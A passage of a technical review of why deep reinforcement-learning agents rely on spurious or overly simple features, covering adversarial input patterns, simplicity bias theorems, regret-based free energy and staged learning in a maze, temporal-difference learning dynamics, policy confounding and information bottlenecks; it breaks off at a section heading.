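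Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels. As expected, changes of colour hardly affected them. The decision-tree agents were the most robust, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses in the object-based agents, so raw pixels are only part of the problem. A list of objects leaves out the background and the colours, but it still includes the opponent's paddle unless someone deletes it.

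### Changes too small to see

The features described so far are visible to a person looking at the screen, but networks also respond to patterns too faint to notice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) looked for such patterns, which it calls high-sensitivity directions. A direction here is a pattern of increases and decreases across an image's pixel values. A direction v is high-sensitivity if adding a small multiple εv to every observation greatly lowers the expected return, while adding a random pattern of the same size barely changes it.

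Korkmaz took one frame from a game, computed a very small change that would alter the agent's action there, and added that same pattern to every frame of a different episode. The agents were variants of DQN playing six Atari games. Korkmaz scored the damage from 0, for no loss, to 1, for the result of choosing the worst action at every step:

| Pattern added to every frame | Damage across the six games |
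|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Computed from one frame of the same game | 0.52 to 1.00 |
| Computed from one frame of a different game | 0.31 to 0.99 |

A pattern computed for one game often ruined play in another, but this depended on how the pattern was computed. With a second standard method, patterns from a different game did almost no damage in three of the six games.

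Training against such attacks did not remove the weakness. Korkmaz took a pattern from an ordinary agent that played Crazy Climber and applied it to agents trained to resist small changes to their input. The pattern reduced their performance by 54.6% in Road Runner and 65.9% in Pong, while random noise reduced it by about 2%.

Korkmaz argues that these directions correspond to real features of the games that help the agent choose actions but that people cannot perceive. The evidence is that the patterns often push the agent towards one particular action. In James Bond, 34.5% of the changed actions became the same one, which kept the player from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The fixed pattern did more damage there (0.61) than a new pattern computed for every frame (0.10), which pushed the agent towards different actions at different moments.

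One of Korkmaz's own proofs shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a controller gives each action a score, a weighted sum of the pixel values, and takes the action with the highest score. Adding a small multiple of action b's weights to any image raises b's score. Korkmaz proves that, under certain conditions, these weights give a high-sensitivity direction. The proof doesn't assume that the weights are on spurious inputs. A linear controller that measured a car's true offset from a weighted sum of thousands of pixels could have the same weakness, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. Sensitivity of this kind shows that a controller is fragile to a carefully chosen disturbance, but it doesn't show whether the controller learned the wrong feature.

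### Too simple, too complex or neither?

None of these studies measured how simple the features were, so placing them in the grid of simple or complex, core or spurious takes some judgement:

| What the agent relied on | Where it fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Running right; the corner of the maze | Simple and spurious | The target never moves, so the agent need not look for the coin or cheese |
| One colour channel | Simple, and spurious only if the designer wanted lines | The value is already in the input, whereas shape takes several pixels to work out |
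| Collecting every key | Neither | Keys are a core feature, and only the value of a spare key changed |
| The opponent's paddle | Spurious, but no simpler than the ball | Each height is a single number |
| The exact position of the shields | Probably complex and spurious | Three pixels make almost no difference to the task |
| Faint patterns across the image | Unclear | One direction in a linear controller is simple by effective degree, but it can involve every pixel |

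The coin and cheese results fit the criticism that training finds rules that are too simple. The Space Invaders result comes closest to the opposite criticism, that the rules are too complex. When the shields were shifted so slightly that people often don't notice, DQN lost most of its score, which might happen if it had tied its actions to the exact layout of the screen. PPO's loss was within the variation between runs, so even this result applies only to particular agents.

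A simplicity prior may do little to stop agents from using the wrong feature in Pong. "Match the opponent's height" and "match the ball's height" have the same form and, when the two heights move together, take about the same number of bits, so a penalty on complexity would barely favour one over the other. Agents may follow the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers, which makes the paddle the cleaner signal. If so, a prior that favours cleaner signals could strengthen their reliance on this spurious feature.

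## Does deep reinforcement learning find simple policies first?

An agent that runs right without looking for the coin may do so because training finds simple rules before complex ones. Researchers first found a strong preference for simple rules in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the most direct evidence comes from a simulated mouse searching a small grid for cheese. The mouse learned crude policies first and more complex, more successful ones later, although something other than simplicity may explain the order.

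### Classifiers that use only the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they knew how complex each feature was. In one, each example has 50 features, and any one of them alone can tell the two classes apart. The first feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs four thresholds to use it. The gap between neighbouring classes is equally wide in every feature.

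To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers randomized one set at a time. They replaced a feature's value in each test example with its value from another example picked at random. This kept the values realistic but broke their link with the label. They then measured how well the network's output still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

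| Training data | Simplest feature randomized | All other features randomized |
|---|---|---|
| One single-threshold feature, 49 with five bands | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| One feature with five bands, 49 with seven | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A handwritten digit joined to a photograph | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

To make the joined images, Shah and colleagues placed a zero from the MNIST digits above a car from CIFAR-10, or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks all used the digit and ignored the vehicle, even though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle photographs alone. Networks also learned the banded features perfectly when the researchers removed the simple one. The preference for the simple feature persisted when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one, and under three training algorithms.

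Simplicity bias could also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, noise limited the single-threshold feature to 95% accuracy, while any one of the seven-band features was still enough to classify every example correctly. The networks relied on the noisy feature anyway and scored about 95%.

None of these features was spurious, since each predicted the label as well in testing as in training. To connect their results with failures in practice, Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features tend to be simple. One exception is the opponent's paddle in Pong, which is no simpler than the ball.

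### What the theorems assume

Shah and colleagues also proved that a small network with one hidden layer develops this preference. In their theorem, each example has d inputs. The first equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones, so it also determines the label, but no single threshold on it separates the two classes. The other d − 2 inputs are noise. The network's output weights stay fixed, and its other weights start small and random.

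The first gradient step shows why the network comes to rely more on the simple input. Each example changes a weight by an amount that depends on the label times the input. For the first input, this product is always 1, so every example moves the weight in the same direction. For the second, it is 0 for negative examples and equally often +1 and −1 for positive ones, so the changes roughly cancel. The theorem shows that after a fixed number of steps the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, and that its weights on the first input exceed those on the second by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 with 10,000 inputs.

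This result covers one artificial dataset and a short period of training. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a more general one in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Their theorem covers any dataset in which a single threshold on one feature separates the classes and the other features need more than one threshold. If training an infinitely wide network converges, the network depends only on the single-threshold feature. The theorem assumes that the features are independent of each other within each class and that the classes are at least twice as far apart on the single-threshold feature as on any other, so the simplest feature is also the most clearly separated one.

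Morwani and colleagues also tested networks trained on real photographs, including pictures of land birds and water birds. The networks' outputs depended on only a few directions in the input, although the rest of the input held enough information to train another accurate classifier.

### Replacing loss with regret

These theorems do not apply to controllers, which gather their own data. Elliott and colleagues instead extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory to describe how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against complexity. Such a learner gives every setting of a network's weights a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

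In supervised learning, a setting loses probability when it predicts the data badly. Elliott and colleagues replaced this prediction loss with regret, the shortfall in expected return compared with the best policy:

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R(w) is the expected return of the policy with weights w. After n episodes, the learner gives w a probability proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−nβG_n(w)).

Here φ(w) is the prior probability of w, β sets how much weight the data get, and G_n(w) is the regret estimated from the n episodes. Elliott and colleagues call the result a generalized posterior.

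The episodes may come from many earlier policies, which would bias a plain average. The estimate therefore weights each episode by its probability under w divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

The total probability of a region of similar policies depends on how well they perform and on how many weight settings the region contains. The local learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly that volume shrinks as the tolerance for lost return tightens, enters through the second of these. With β = 1, and leaving out smaller terms, the region's free energy is

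F ≈ nG + λ log n,

and a lower free energy means a higher probability. The cost of regret grows in proportion to n, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy with high regret can therefore be the more probable one early on, but a better policy overtakes it once there are enough data. Marty and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in classifiers.

### A switch between two policies

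Suppose a mouse can follow either of two policies. Policy A goes to the corner where the cheese usually is, with regret 0.1 and λ = 10. Policy B goes to the cheese wherever it is, with regret 0 and λ = 30. Using natural logarithms, their free energies are:

| Episodes | Policy A: 0.1n + 10 log n | Policy B: 30 log n | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 138 | A |
| 1,000 | 169 | 207 | A |
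| 2,000 | 276 | 228 | B |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 276 | B |

The switch comes at the number of episodes n* where the two are equal:

n* / log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret) = 20 / 0.1 = 200,

which gives n* ≈ 1,457. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 1,400 episodes policy A is about 130 times as probable as B, and at 1,500 policy B is about 40 times as probable as A.

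The timing also depends on how often training exposes the difference between the policies. If the cheese is away from the corner half as often, policy A's regret falls to 0.05 and the switch moves to about 3,230 episodes. If training stopped earlier, the mouse would still head for the corner. Consistent with this, CoinRun agents ran past the coin less often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

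Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, reached a related result without assuming anything about simplicity. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and one training level in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 in average return. Their theorem shows that training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible return can stop at that policy. The free-energy formula adds a reason to expect this when going to the corner is simpler than going to the cheese.

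As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep choosing training levels on which the agent has high regret. In the formula, this would widen the regret gap and make the switch happen earlier. In their experiments, agents trained this way were more likely to go to the cheese than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though some still went to the corner.

### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott and colleagues tested their prediction in a simplified version of Abdel Sadek's maze. The mouse starts in a random cell of an 11 by 11 grid with no inner walls. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted according to the number of steps it took. The cheese appears in a random cell in a fraction α of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest.

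A network with 15 convolutional layers controlled the mouse. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. Training moved through long plateaus, with rapid changes of behaviour between them. The complexity estimates below are means and standard deviations across 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98:

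| Phase | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 ± 6 |
| **2b** | Takes a shortest path to the corner, and picks one through the cheese if it can | 126 ± 47 |
| **3** | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 ± 85 |

Elliott and colleagues also defined a phase 2a, in which the mouse goes straight to the corner, ignoring the cheese. In phase 2b, the mouse finds the cheese only when the cheese is directly above it, directly to its left, or both above and to the left. About 29% of random placements meet this condition, so with α = 0.6 a perfect phase 2b policy would reach the cheese in 57.5% of training episodes.

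Regret fell sharply and λ rose sharply at each transition, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They found all three phases in 23 of the 25 runs. However, they chose the settings that produced both transitions most often, so this rate does not show how common the full sequence is in general.

The increase in λ per unit of regret removed differed between the two transitions (p ≈ 0.0001), so the rise in λ was not just the fall in regret measured another way. The overall size of the weights rose smoothly, so a researcher who measured complexity by weight size would have missed the stages.

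The researchers also estimated λ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. In those episodes, policies from phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret, so they earn the same return. The estimate still often spiked or changed direction when the mouse moved from one phase to the other. It varied much more between runs than the ordinary estimate, but it suggests that λ can reveal a change in a controller's rule that doesn't affect its training score.

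The stages depended on how often the cheese was in the corner. When it was always there (α = 0), the mouse learned to go to the corner and kept doing so when the researchers moved the cheese. When the cheese was always in a random cell (α = 1), the mouse never went through the corner-seeking phases. At the intermediate values of α, some or all of these phases appeared. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, every mouse went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. The theory allows this, because at every n either a simpler policy or one with less regret may be favored over a middle policy.

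The timing of the first transition matches the theory only in part. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of training updates between phases 1 and 2b as

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ),

which predicted the time in every run to within about 9%. With α = 0.6, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.98 lengthens the wait from about 740 updates to 990. That fits the theory, because a more patient mouse loses less return by bumping into walls on its way to the corner, so phase 1 has less of a disadvantage.

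The effect of α is harder to explain. With γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 lengthens the wait from about 850 to 990 updates. A phase 2b mouse finds randomly placed cheese far more often than a phase 1 mouse, so a larger α should widen the regret gap between them. The formula would then predict an earlier switch, unless the complexity gap also widened.

### Other explanations for the stages

One reason for such a mismatch is that the theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which compares all weight settings at once. Gradient descent starts from one setting and moves to others nearby, so it may stay with a simple policy because it has not found a path to a better one, even if a Bayesian learner would already have switched. Elliott and colleagues leave the relation between the two kinds of learning as an open problem. In supervised learning, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise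 Development in Transformers* (2025) had already used λ to track a language model through gradient training, but a link between λ and stages of learning does not show that simplicity causes those stages.

The proof also requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy's expected return from the same starting point. Deterministic environments like the grid meet this condition. In a game of chance, a poor policy can beat that return by luck, so the proof doesn't apply.

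Plateaus can also arise because an agent's behaviour determines what it learns from. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, showed that this can make an agent learn one thing at a time, even when learning several together would be faster. The same effect seems possible in the mouse's training. REINFORCE scales each update by the return, so an episode in which the mouse never reaches the cheese contributes nothing. A mouse that goes only up and left almost never reaches cheese below it or to its right, so it has little experience from which to learn to go there.

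The rise in λ does not settle which explanation is right. A mouse that learns one skill at a time and keeps each one will have a more complex policy after every step, whatever determined the order of the skills. The experiment covers only one small environment and uses a method with no critic. In SAC and PPO, errors in the critic could also affect which policies training finds first.

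## What pushes reinforcement learning towards complex or accidental features?

Most deep reinforcement-learning agents train a value function by temporal-difference learning, which can push a network towards memorising the value of each state separately. The agent's own behaviour can also favour accidental features. Once an agent settles into a routine, it mainly sees the situations along its usual path, and a cue that holds only there can predict reward as well as a core feature does.

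### Why the jagged parts come first

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which parts of a value function temporal-difference learning gets right first. They call a value function smooth if each state's value is close to the average value of the states that follow it. A value function can be smooth over time even when successive states look very different, as when a game character walks through a door into a new level and the whole screen changes.

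The analysis starts with a table that stores one value per state, under a fixed policy. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and R the list of expected rewards. With small steps, temporal-difference learning changes the estimates V at the rate

dV/dt = R + γPV − V.

The true values V* satisfy V* = R + γPV*. Subtracting this from the equation above shows how the error D = V − V* changes:

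dD/dt = −(I − γP)D,

where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of P is a pattern of values v that P only rescales, so that Pv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. If the error is c times such a pattern, the right-hand side becomes −(1 − γλ)cv. The pattern therefore keeps its shape while its size shrinks:

c(t) = c(0) · exp(−(1 − γλ)t).

A pattern with the same value everywhere has λ = 1 and shrinks at the slow rate 1 − γ, while one that flips sign at every step has λ = −1 and shrinks at the rate 1 + γ. If the table learned from complete returns instead of its own estimates, every pattern would shrink at the rate 1.

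Take two states, A and B, where the agent switches state with probability 0.9 at each step, and let γ = 0.99:

| Error pattern | λ | Rate, 1 − γλ | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same error in A and B** | 1 | 0.01 | 69 |
| **Opposite errors in A and B** | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 1.792 | 0.39 |

Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 at each step and state B gives nothing. The true values are 50.28 and 49.72. Starting from zero, the estimates at time 3 (about 30 updates of each state with a step size of 0.1) are 1.76 and 1.20. Their difference is 0.555, almost exactly the correct 0.558, but their average is 1.48 instead of 50.

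The squared temporal-difference error has the same bias. It weights each pattern by (1 − γλ)², so an error of a given size counts about 32,000 times as much in the second pattern as in the first.

This order need not hurt a controller directly, because choosing an action depends on differences between values, not their overall level. The effect also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.5, the two rates are 0.5 and 1.4, so the slow pattern is no longer learned very slowly. Targets that add up n steps of real reward before using an estimate change the rates to 1 − (γλ)ⁿ, which gives 0.02 and 0.37 for n = 2 and the original γ. PPO's value targets usually blend many values of n, so the effect should be weaker in PPO than in algorithms that use one-step targets.

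*Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a method that learns to predict which states follow which over the long run. Raising γ amplified the existing patterns, including the jagged ones, and made training less stable. Treating several time steps as a single step damped the jagged patterns. In a simulated four-room building, it also improved performance, which raising γ alone did not do.

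### From jagged targets to memorising

A network uses the same weights for many states, so an update for one state also changes its output for others. Lyle and colleagues call this interference. Generalisation depends on it, because an agent can only do better in an unfamiliar state if training on familiar ones changes what it does there. But interference can also make training unstable, since an update may disturb the estimates used as training targets.

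Early targets that vary sharply from one state to the next may teach a network to keep states apart, and this can do lasting harm. In an experiment in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022), networks were trained first on rapidly varying targets and then on a value function. They fitted the states they trained on but did badly on states in between. Lyle describes such memorising as a subtle form of capacity loss, the tendency of networks to become worse at learning new targets as training goes on.

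Lyle and colleagues measured interference in full-sized agents by updating the network on each of a set of stored transitions separately, starting from the same weights each time. They recorded how much each update changed the output for every state in the set, which gives a matrix with one row per update. In a lookup table, each update changes only its own state, so the matrix has full rank. In a network with a single parameter, the rows are all multiples of one another, so the rank is 1. The update rank is the number of singular values of this matrix that exceed a tenth of the largest one, and a high value suggests that the agent is memorising.

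In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of DQN agents rose within about five million frames to well above that of an untrained network. Agents trained without reward kept a low update rank. This is consistent with the theory, because an agent without rewards has nothing jagged to fit.

The researchers then compared actors with critics in Procgen, training on 10 levels per game. They used ordinary PPO, whose actor and critic share layers, and DAAC, which gives each its own network. Early in training, DAAC's critic had the highest update rank in every game tested, and the actors had the lowest. Later, the actors' update rank sometimes overtook that of DAAC's critic. Temporal-difference learning therefore seems to affect the value function first, and the policy mainly when the two share layers.

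Another reason for critics to memorise is that predicting future reward can require details specific to a level. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot that inspects parts on an assembly line. The robot only needs to know whether a part is defective to accept or reject it, but to predict its future reward it must also know how many parts remain, which differs from level to level. A perfect critic would need this detail regardless of how it learned.

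Their measurements in Procgen agree. Separating PPO's actor and critic left the actor's internal features with 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than the shared features had, and the critic's with 35% more. The critic still affects the policy after separation, because its estimates influence which actions the agent tries and therefore what data it collects.

Neither study tested whether the memorised details were spurious features. A high update rank shows that a network treats states separately. This makes the network more likely to learn a rule based on memorised details, such as the trees and signs, but the rank does not identify which inputs the rule uses.

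### Copying a trained policy into a fresh network

If early targets cause the memorising, a network that never trains on them should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a freshly initialised network (the student) learns to copy a trained one (the teacher).

In four Atari games, students copied either a DQN teacher's Q-values or its chosen actions. With random noise added to the screen, both kinds of student kept to their original action more consistently than the teacher did. Students that copied actions were the most robust and matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games.

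In Procgen, students copied the policies of PPO agents and were tested on new levels instead of noise. Their generalisation gap was no larger than their teachers', and they scored clearly higher than their teachers on unseen levels in five games, including BigFish and BossFight. The benefit varied a lot between games.

Lyle and colleagues attribute the gain from distillation both to training the student without temporal-difference updates and to the fixed targets that a finished teacher provides. Their experiments do not separate these two factors. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the absence of temporal-difference updates explains the gain only indirectly, and offers an explanation that requires neither factor.

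Weltevrede and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must reach a target. In training, its shoulder sits at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees around the target, and in testing it can sit at any angle. The right movement relative to the arm is always the same, so the controller should ignore the angle. For very wide networks and such symmetries, they proved a limit on how much worse a distilled policy can be than the best one. The limit tightens when the policy averages over more students and when the training data cover more of the angles. In experiments that did not meet all these assumptions, groups of students trained on varied data still generalised significantly better than the original agent.

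A gain from distillation is thus weak evidence that temporal-difference learning caused the original problem. Distillation also can't supply evidence missing from the training data, so if the teacher steers by the shadow, the student may well learn to do the same.

### Are value networks too jagged or too smooth?

In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) found that value networks were too smooth to fit the true values, which looks like the opposite problem. Spectral bias is networks' tendency to learn slowly varying functions much faster than rapidly varying ones.

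Their test problem has a single number between 0 and 1 as its state, and the reward equals that number. Each of two actions moves the agent according to a random zigzag line with a fixed number of corners. These simple rules produce a complex value function, because each further step ahead applies a zigzag to the result of the last one. The true value function contained more high frequencies when the agent looked further ahead or when γ rose from 0.1 towards 0.99.

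A four-layer network trained by Q-learning for 400 passes through the data produced a curve that was far too smooth. The same network did no better when the researchers trained it directly on the true values, which suggests that temporal-difference learning was not the cause. A 12-layer network also failed to fit the function. The four-layer network fitted well after 2,000 passes, so it could represent the function but learned it slowly.

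The researchers then replaced the first layer with sine waves of various frequencies, known as Fourier features, which make rapid variation easier to learn. This network fitted the values in 400 passes. In SAC agents controlling simulated robots, the same change improved returns on the more complex tasks and made no difference on the simpler ones. When the task was to make a four-legged robot run, the modified network matched the ordinary one with a sixth of the updates. These tests measured how well agents learned the training task, not how they performed under a distribution shift.

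The two findings are more compatible than they look, partly because they concern different kinds of smoothness. Lyle and colleagues compare a state with the states that follow it, while Yang and colleagues compare inputs that are numerically close. A value function can be smooth in the first sense but not the second. Since V(s) equals the expected reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, a state's value can differ from the average value of its successors by at most twice the largest reward. That is small compared with the values, which can reach 100 times the largest reward when γ = 0.99. Yet in the zigzag problem, two almost identical starting numbers can soon lead to distant ones and so have quite different values.

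The studies also look at different failures, and a network can have both. It can miss fine detail in the true values and still treat the states it trained on as too unrelated to each other. Both studies agree that localised updates help keep training stable. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage of Fourier features, which let SAC run without its usual stabilising copy of the critic with only minor losses on seven of eight tasks. Lyle and colleagues accept the benefit but argue that localised updates also make the network generalise worse.

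Which failure matters more seems to depend on the task. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) gave DQN agents Chebyshev polynomials as input features. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, polynomials up to degree 4 worked well, but performance collapsed with polynomials up to degree 8. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, going up to degree 8 led to a better policy. According to the paper, the higher-degree terms fit noise in the targets when the true values are simple and real structure when they are complex.

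### Habits that work only on the usual path

An agent can also learn an accidental rule without any error in its value estimates. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes policy confounding, in which an agent's own policy creates correlations that the environment does not guarantee. In CoinRun, by contrast, the designers created the misleading pattern by putting the coin at the end of every level.

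Suppose an agent bases its decisions on only some of the variables it has observed, written Φ(s). Its policy π confounds this representation if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if a similar inequality holds for the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward when the agent meets these values on its usual path. On the right, "do" means setting the variables by hand and considering every state that shares them, including states the agent never visits.

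In one of their gridworlds, the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for reaching the right goal, -1 for reaching the wrong one, and -0.1 for each step. The agent receives a record of its recent observations, so it can look up the colour later.

A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From its second step on, it can infer the signal's colour from its location, so it can ignore the signal. On its usual path, reaching the green goal always earns 1. If someone placed the agent there, the reward could be 1 or −1, depending on the signal. The policy therefore confounds a representation that contains only location, because location reliably predicts the reward only while the agent follows that policy.

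To test for this habit, the researchers added ice that makes the agent slide from one path to the other. Every place the agent could reach in the icy maze was also reachable in the original maze. PPO's return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on its two paths, while its return in the original maze stayed high. PPO showed the same pattern in two other gridworlds.

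The researchers also changed the signal in the agent's record and measured how much the policy's action probabilities shifted. After 10,000 steps of training, this had a large effect at the end of the upper path, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start, so the agent had learned to use the core feature and then stopped using it.

More varied experience helped in most cases:

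| Agent | What it trained on | Result off the usual path |
|---|---|---|
| **DQN** | Its last 100,000 experiences | Stayed good in all three gridworlds |
| **DQN** | Its last 10,000 experiences | Got worse as training went on |
| **DQN** | Its last 10,000 in the T-Maze, with 10% random actions | Stayed good |
| **PPO** | Fresh experience, with random actions replacing 20% of its own | Stayed good in the T-Maze but not in a maze with a key and a door |

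Stored experience can mislead a learner when the agent that collected it had memory. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the agent that collected the data remembered its first move and always chose a second move to match, so every stored run earned a reward of 1. A learner that sees only the second half of each run would conclude that any second move is worth 1.

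Suau and colleagues proved that a representation that works along the agent's own path never needs more variables than one that works everywhere, and sometimes needs fewer. But the simplest representation for the path may contain a variable that is useless elsewhere. If an agent always starts in the same place and takes the same route, it can work out where it is from the time alone, so it can act on a clock and ignore its location. This may be why the *Sonic* agent was sensitive to the on-screen timer.

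### Giving rare cases more weight

Changing the update rule can weaken these habits. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies an agent that must pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training, the agent starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key when it reaches location 6, near the door. In the test, it starts at location 6 without the key and has to go back for it.

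A policy-gradient method can scale its updates by the Q-value or by the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the critic's estimate for the situation. At location 6, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. An update scaled by 0 does nothing, so the rare visits without the key teach the agent nothing about moving right. The advantages are different. If the critic sees only the location, they are:

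| Chance of choosing the best action at each step | Visits to location 6 with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| **0.7** | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| **0.9** | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, the common case produces almost no update, while the rare case pushes strongly against moving right. Both methods give the same update when averaged over unlimited data, but they differ in practice because a small batch may contain only the common case, which Q-values would keep reinforcing.

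In three gridworlds, agents trained on advantages did well on and off their usual paths, while agents trained on Q-values did well only on their usual paths. PPO failed in the earlier study even though it normally uses advantages. To explain this, Suau points to the common practice of rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which enlarges the tiny ones. In the corridor, agents trained with this rescaling failed the test. All three gridworlds were built to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

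### Does this contradict learning simple policies first?

Elliott and colleagues found that the mouse's policy became more complex as it trained, but their experiment largely left out the two pressures described here:

| Pressure | What it affects | When it is strongest | In the mouse's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jagged temporal-difference targets** | The value function, and the policy if they share layers | Early | Absent, as there was no critic |
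| **Policy confounding** | The policy and the value function | Late, once the agent has a routine | Probably weak, as the mouse and cheese started in varied places |

A critic can therefore memorise states while the policy it guides is still crude. In Procgen, the actors' update rank later rises, which fits the idea that policies become more complex with training, although update rank and the local learning coefficient measure different things.

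The T-Maze is harder to fit into a simple-to-complex sequence, since its agent learned to use the signal and later stopped using it. The free-energy formula could be consistent with this. On the agent's usual paths, a policy that ignores the signal after the first step gets as much reward as one that keeps checking it. Reward alone doesn't favour either policy, because the standard objective has no penalty for using an observation. With no difference in regret, the formula favours the less complex policy. Nobody has measured whether the local learning coefficient in the T-Maze falls when the agent stops using the signal.

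Longer training thus had opposite effects in the two experiments. The mouse kept encountering cheese away from the corner and lost reward until it learned the more complex rule. In the T-Maze, the agent no longer encountered situations where forgetting the signal reduced its reward, so it would have been more robust if training had stopped earlier.

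## Does limiting what a controller takes from its observations make it robust?

The standard objective doesn't penalize a controller for using an input, so a car that steers by its offset gains no reward by ignoring the shadow, the trees and the signs. An information bottleneck adds a penalty for every bit that the controller takes from its observations. Controllers trained this way have often performed better with noisy sensors, missing observations and changed physics, although they tend to earn less reward in training. It is much less clear whether a bottleneck also prevents reliance on a spurious feature, because hardly any of the experiments included such a feature.

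### A price on every bit

A bottleneck splits the controller into two networks. An encoder turns the observation s into a representation z, a short list of numbers with random noise added, and a policy chooses the action from z alone. Adding more noise reduces the information z contains about s.

To count the bits exactly, a designer would need to know how often each z occurs across all observations. The variational information bottleneck avoids this by comparing the encoder's output with a fixed distribution q(z), usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training then maximises

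expected return − β · E[log p(z|s) − log q(z)],

where p(z|s) is the probability that the encoder produces z from s, and β is the price. The average in the second term is never smaller than the mutual information between s and z, so keeping it low limits what z can carry.

If the encoder outputs a number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1) − log σ. An encoder that ignores its input can output μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes the penalty zero. An encoder that sets μ to −1 or +1 depending on the car's side of the lane, with σ = 0.5, has a penalty of 0.82 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits, so the penalty is 1.18 bits. The side of the lane has only two possible values and so carries at most 1 bit, which means the penalty slightly overestimates the information passed on.

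*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) penalized agents only for using information about their goal. The agents learned to find an object in a grid of small rooms and were then tested in larger rooms, where they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 56% for a standard actor-critic agent. The same network trained without the penalty succeeded only 44% of the time, so the gain did not come from the network's design.

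In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019), Igl, Ciosek and colleagues penalized PPO agents for the information they encoded about the whole observation, then tested them on new CoinRun levels. Noise in the encoder can lead to bad actions that end an episode early, so the researchers switched it off while the agent collected experience. Their agent beat the previous best test score, but it was also trained with weight decay and altered images. Without these, its test score eventually fell as training continued. An agent that ran right without looking for the coin could also have done well on this test.

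In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) changed the physics instead. They trained agents to balance poles of length 0.45 to 0.55, then tested them on lengths from 0.1 to 1.7. An ordinary agent failed at unfamiliar lengths, while one with a bottleneck coped with almost all of them. Agents couldn't learn if the penalty on the information their encoder kept was high from the start, so the researchers began with no penalty and raised it gradually. The number of unfamiliar settings an agent could handle rose with the penalty, then dropped sharply once the encoder had lost information that the task required. The researchers seem to have picked the best penalty after evaluating a range of them, which would exaggerate the benefit.

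In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) found that bottlenecked policies using camera and depth images were often much more robust to sensor noise and to irrelevant changes such as a new background colour.

### Charging only for surprises

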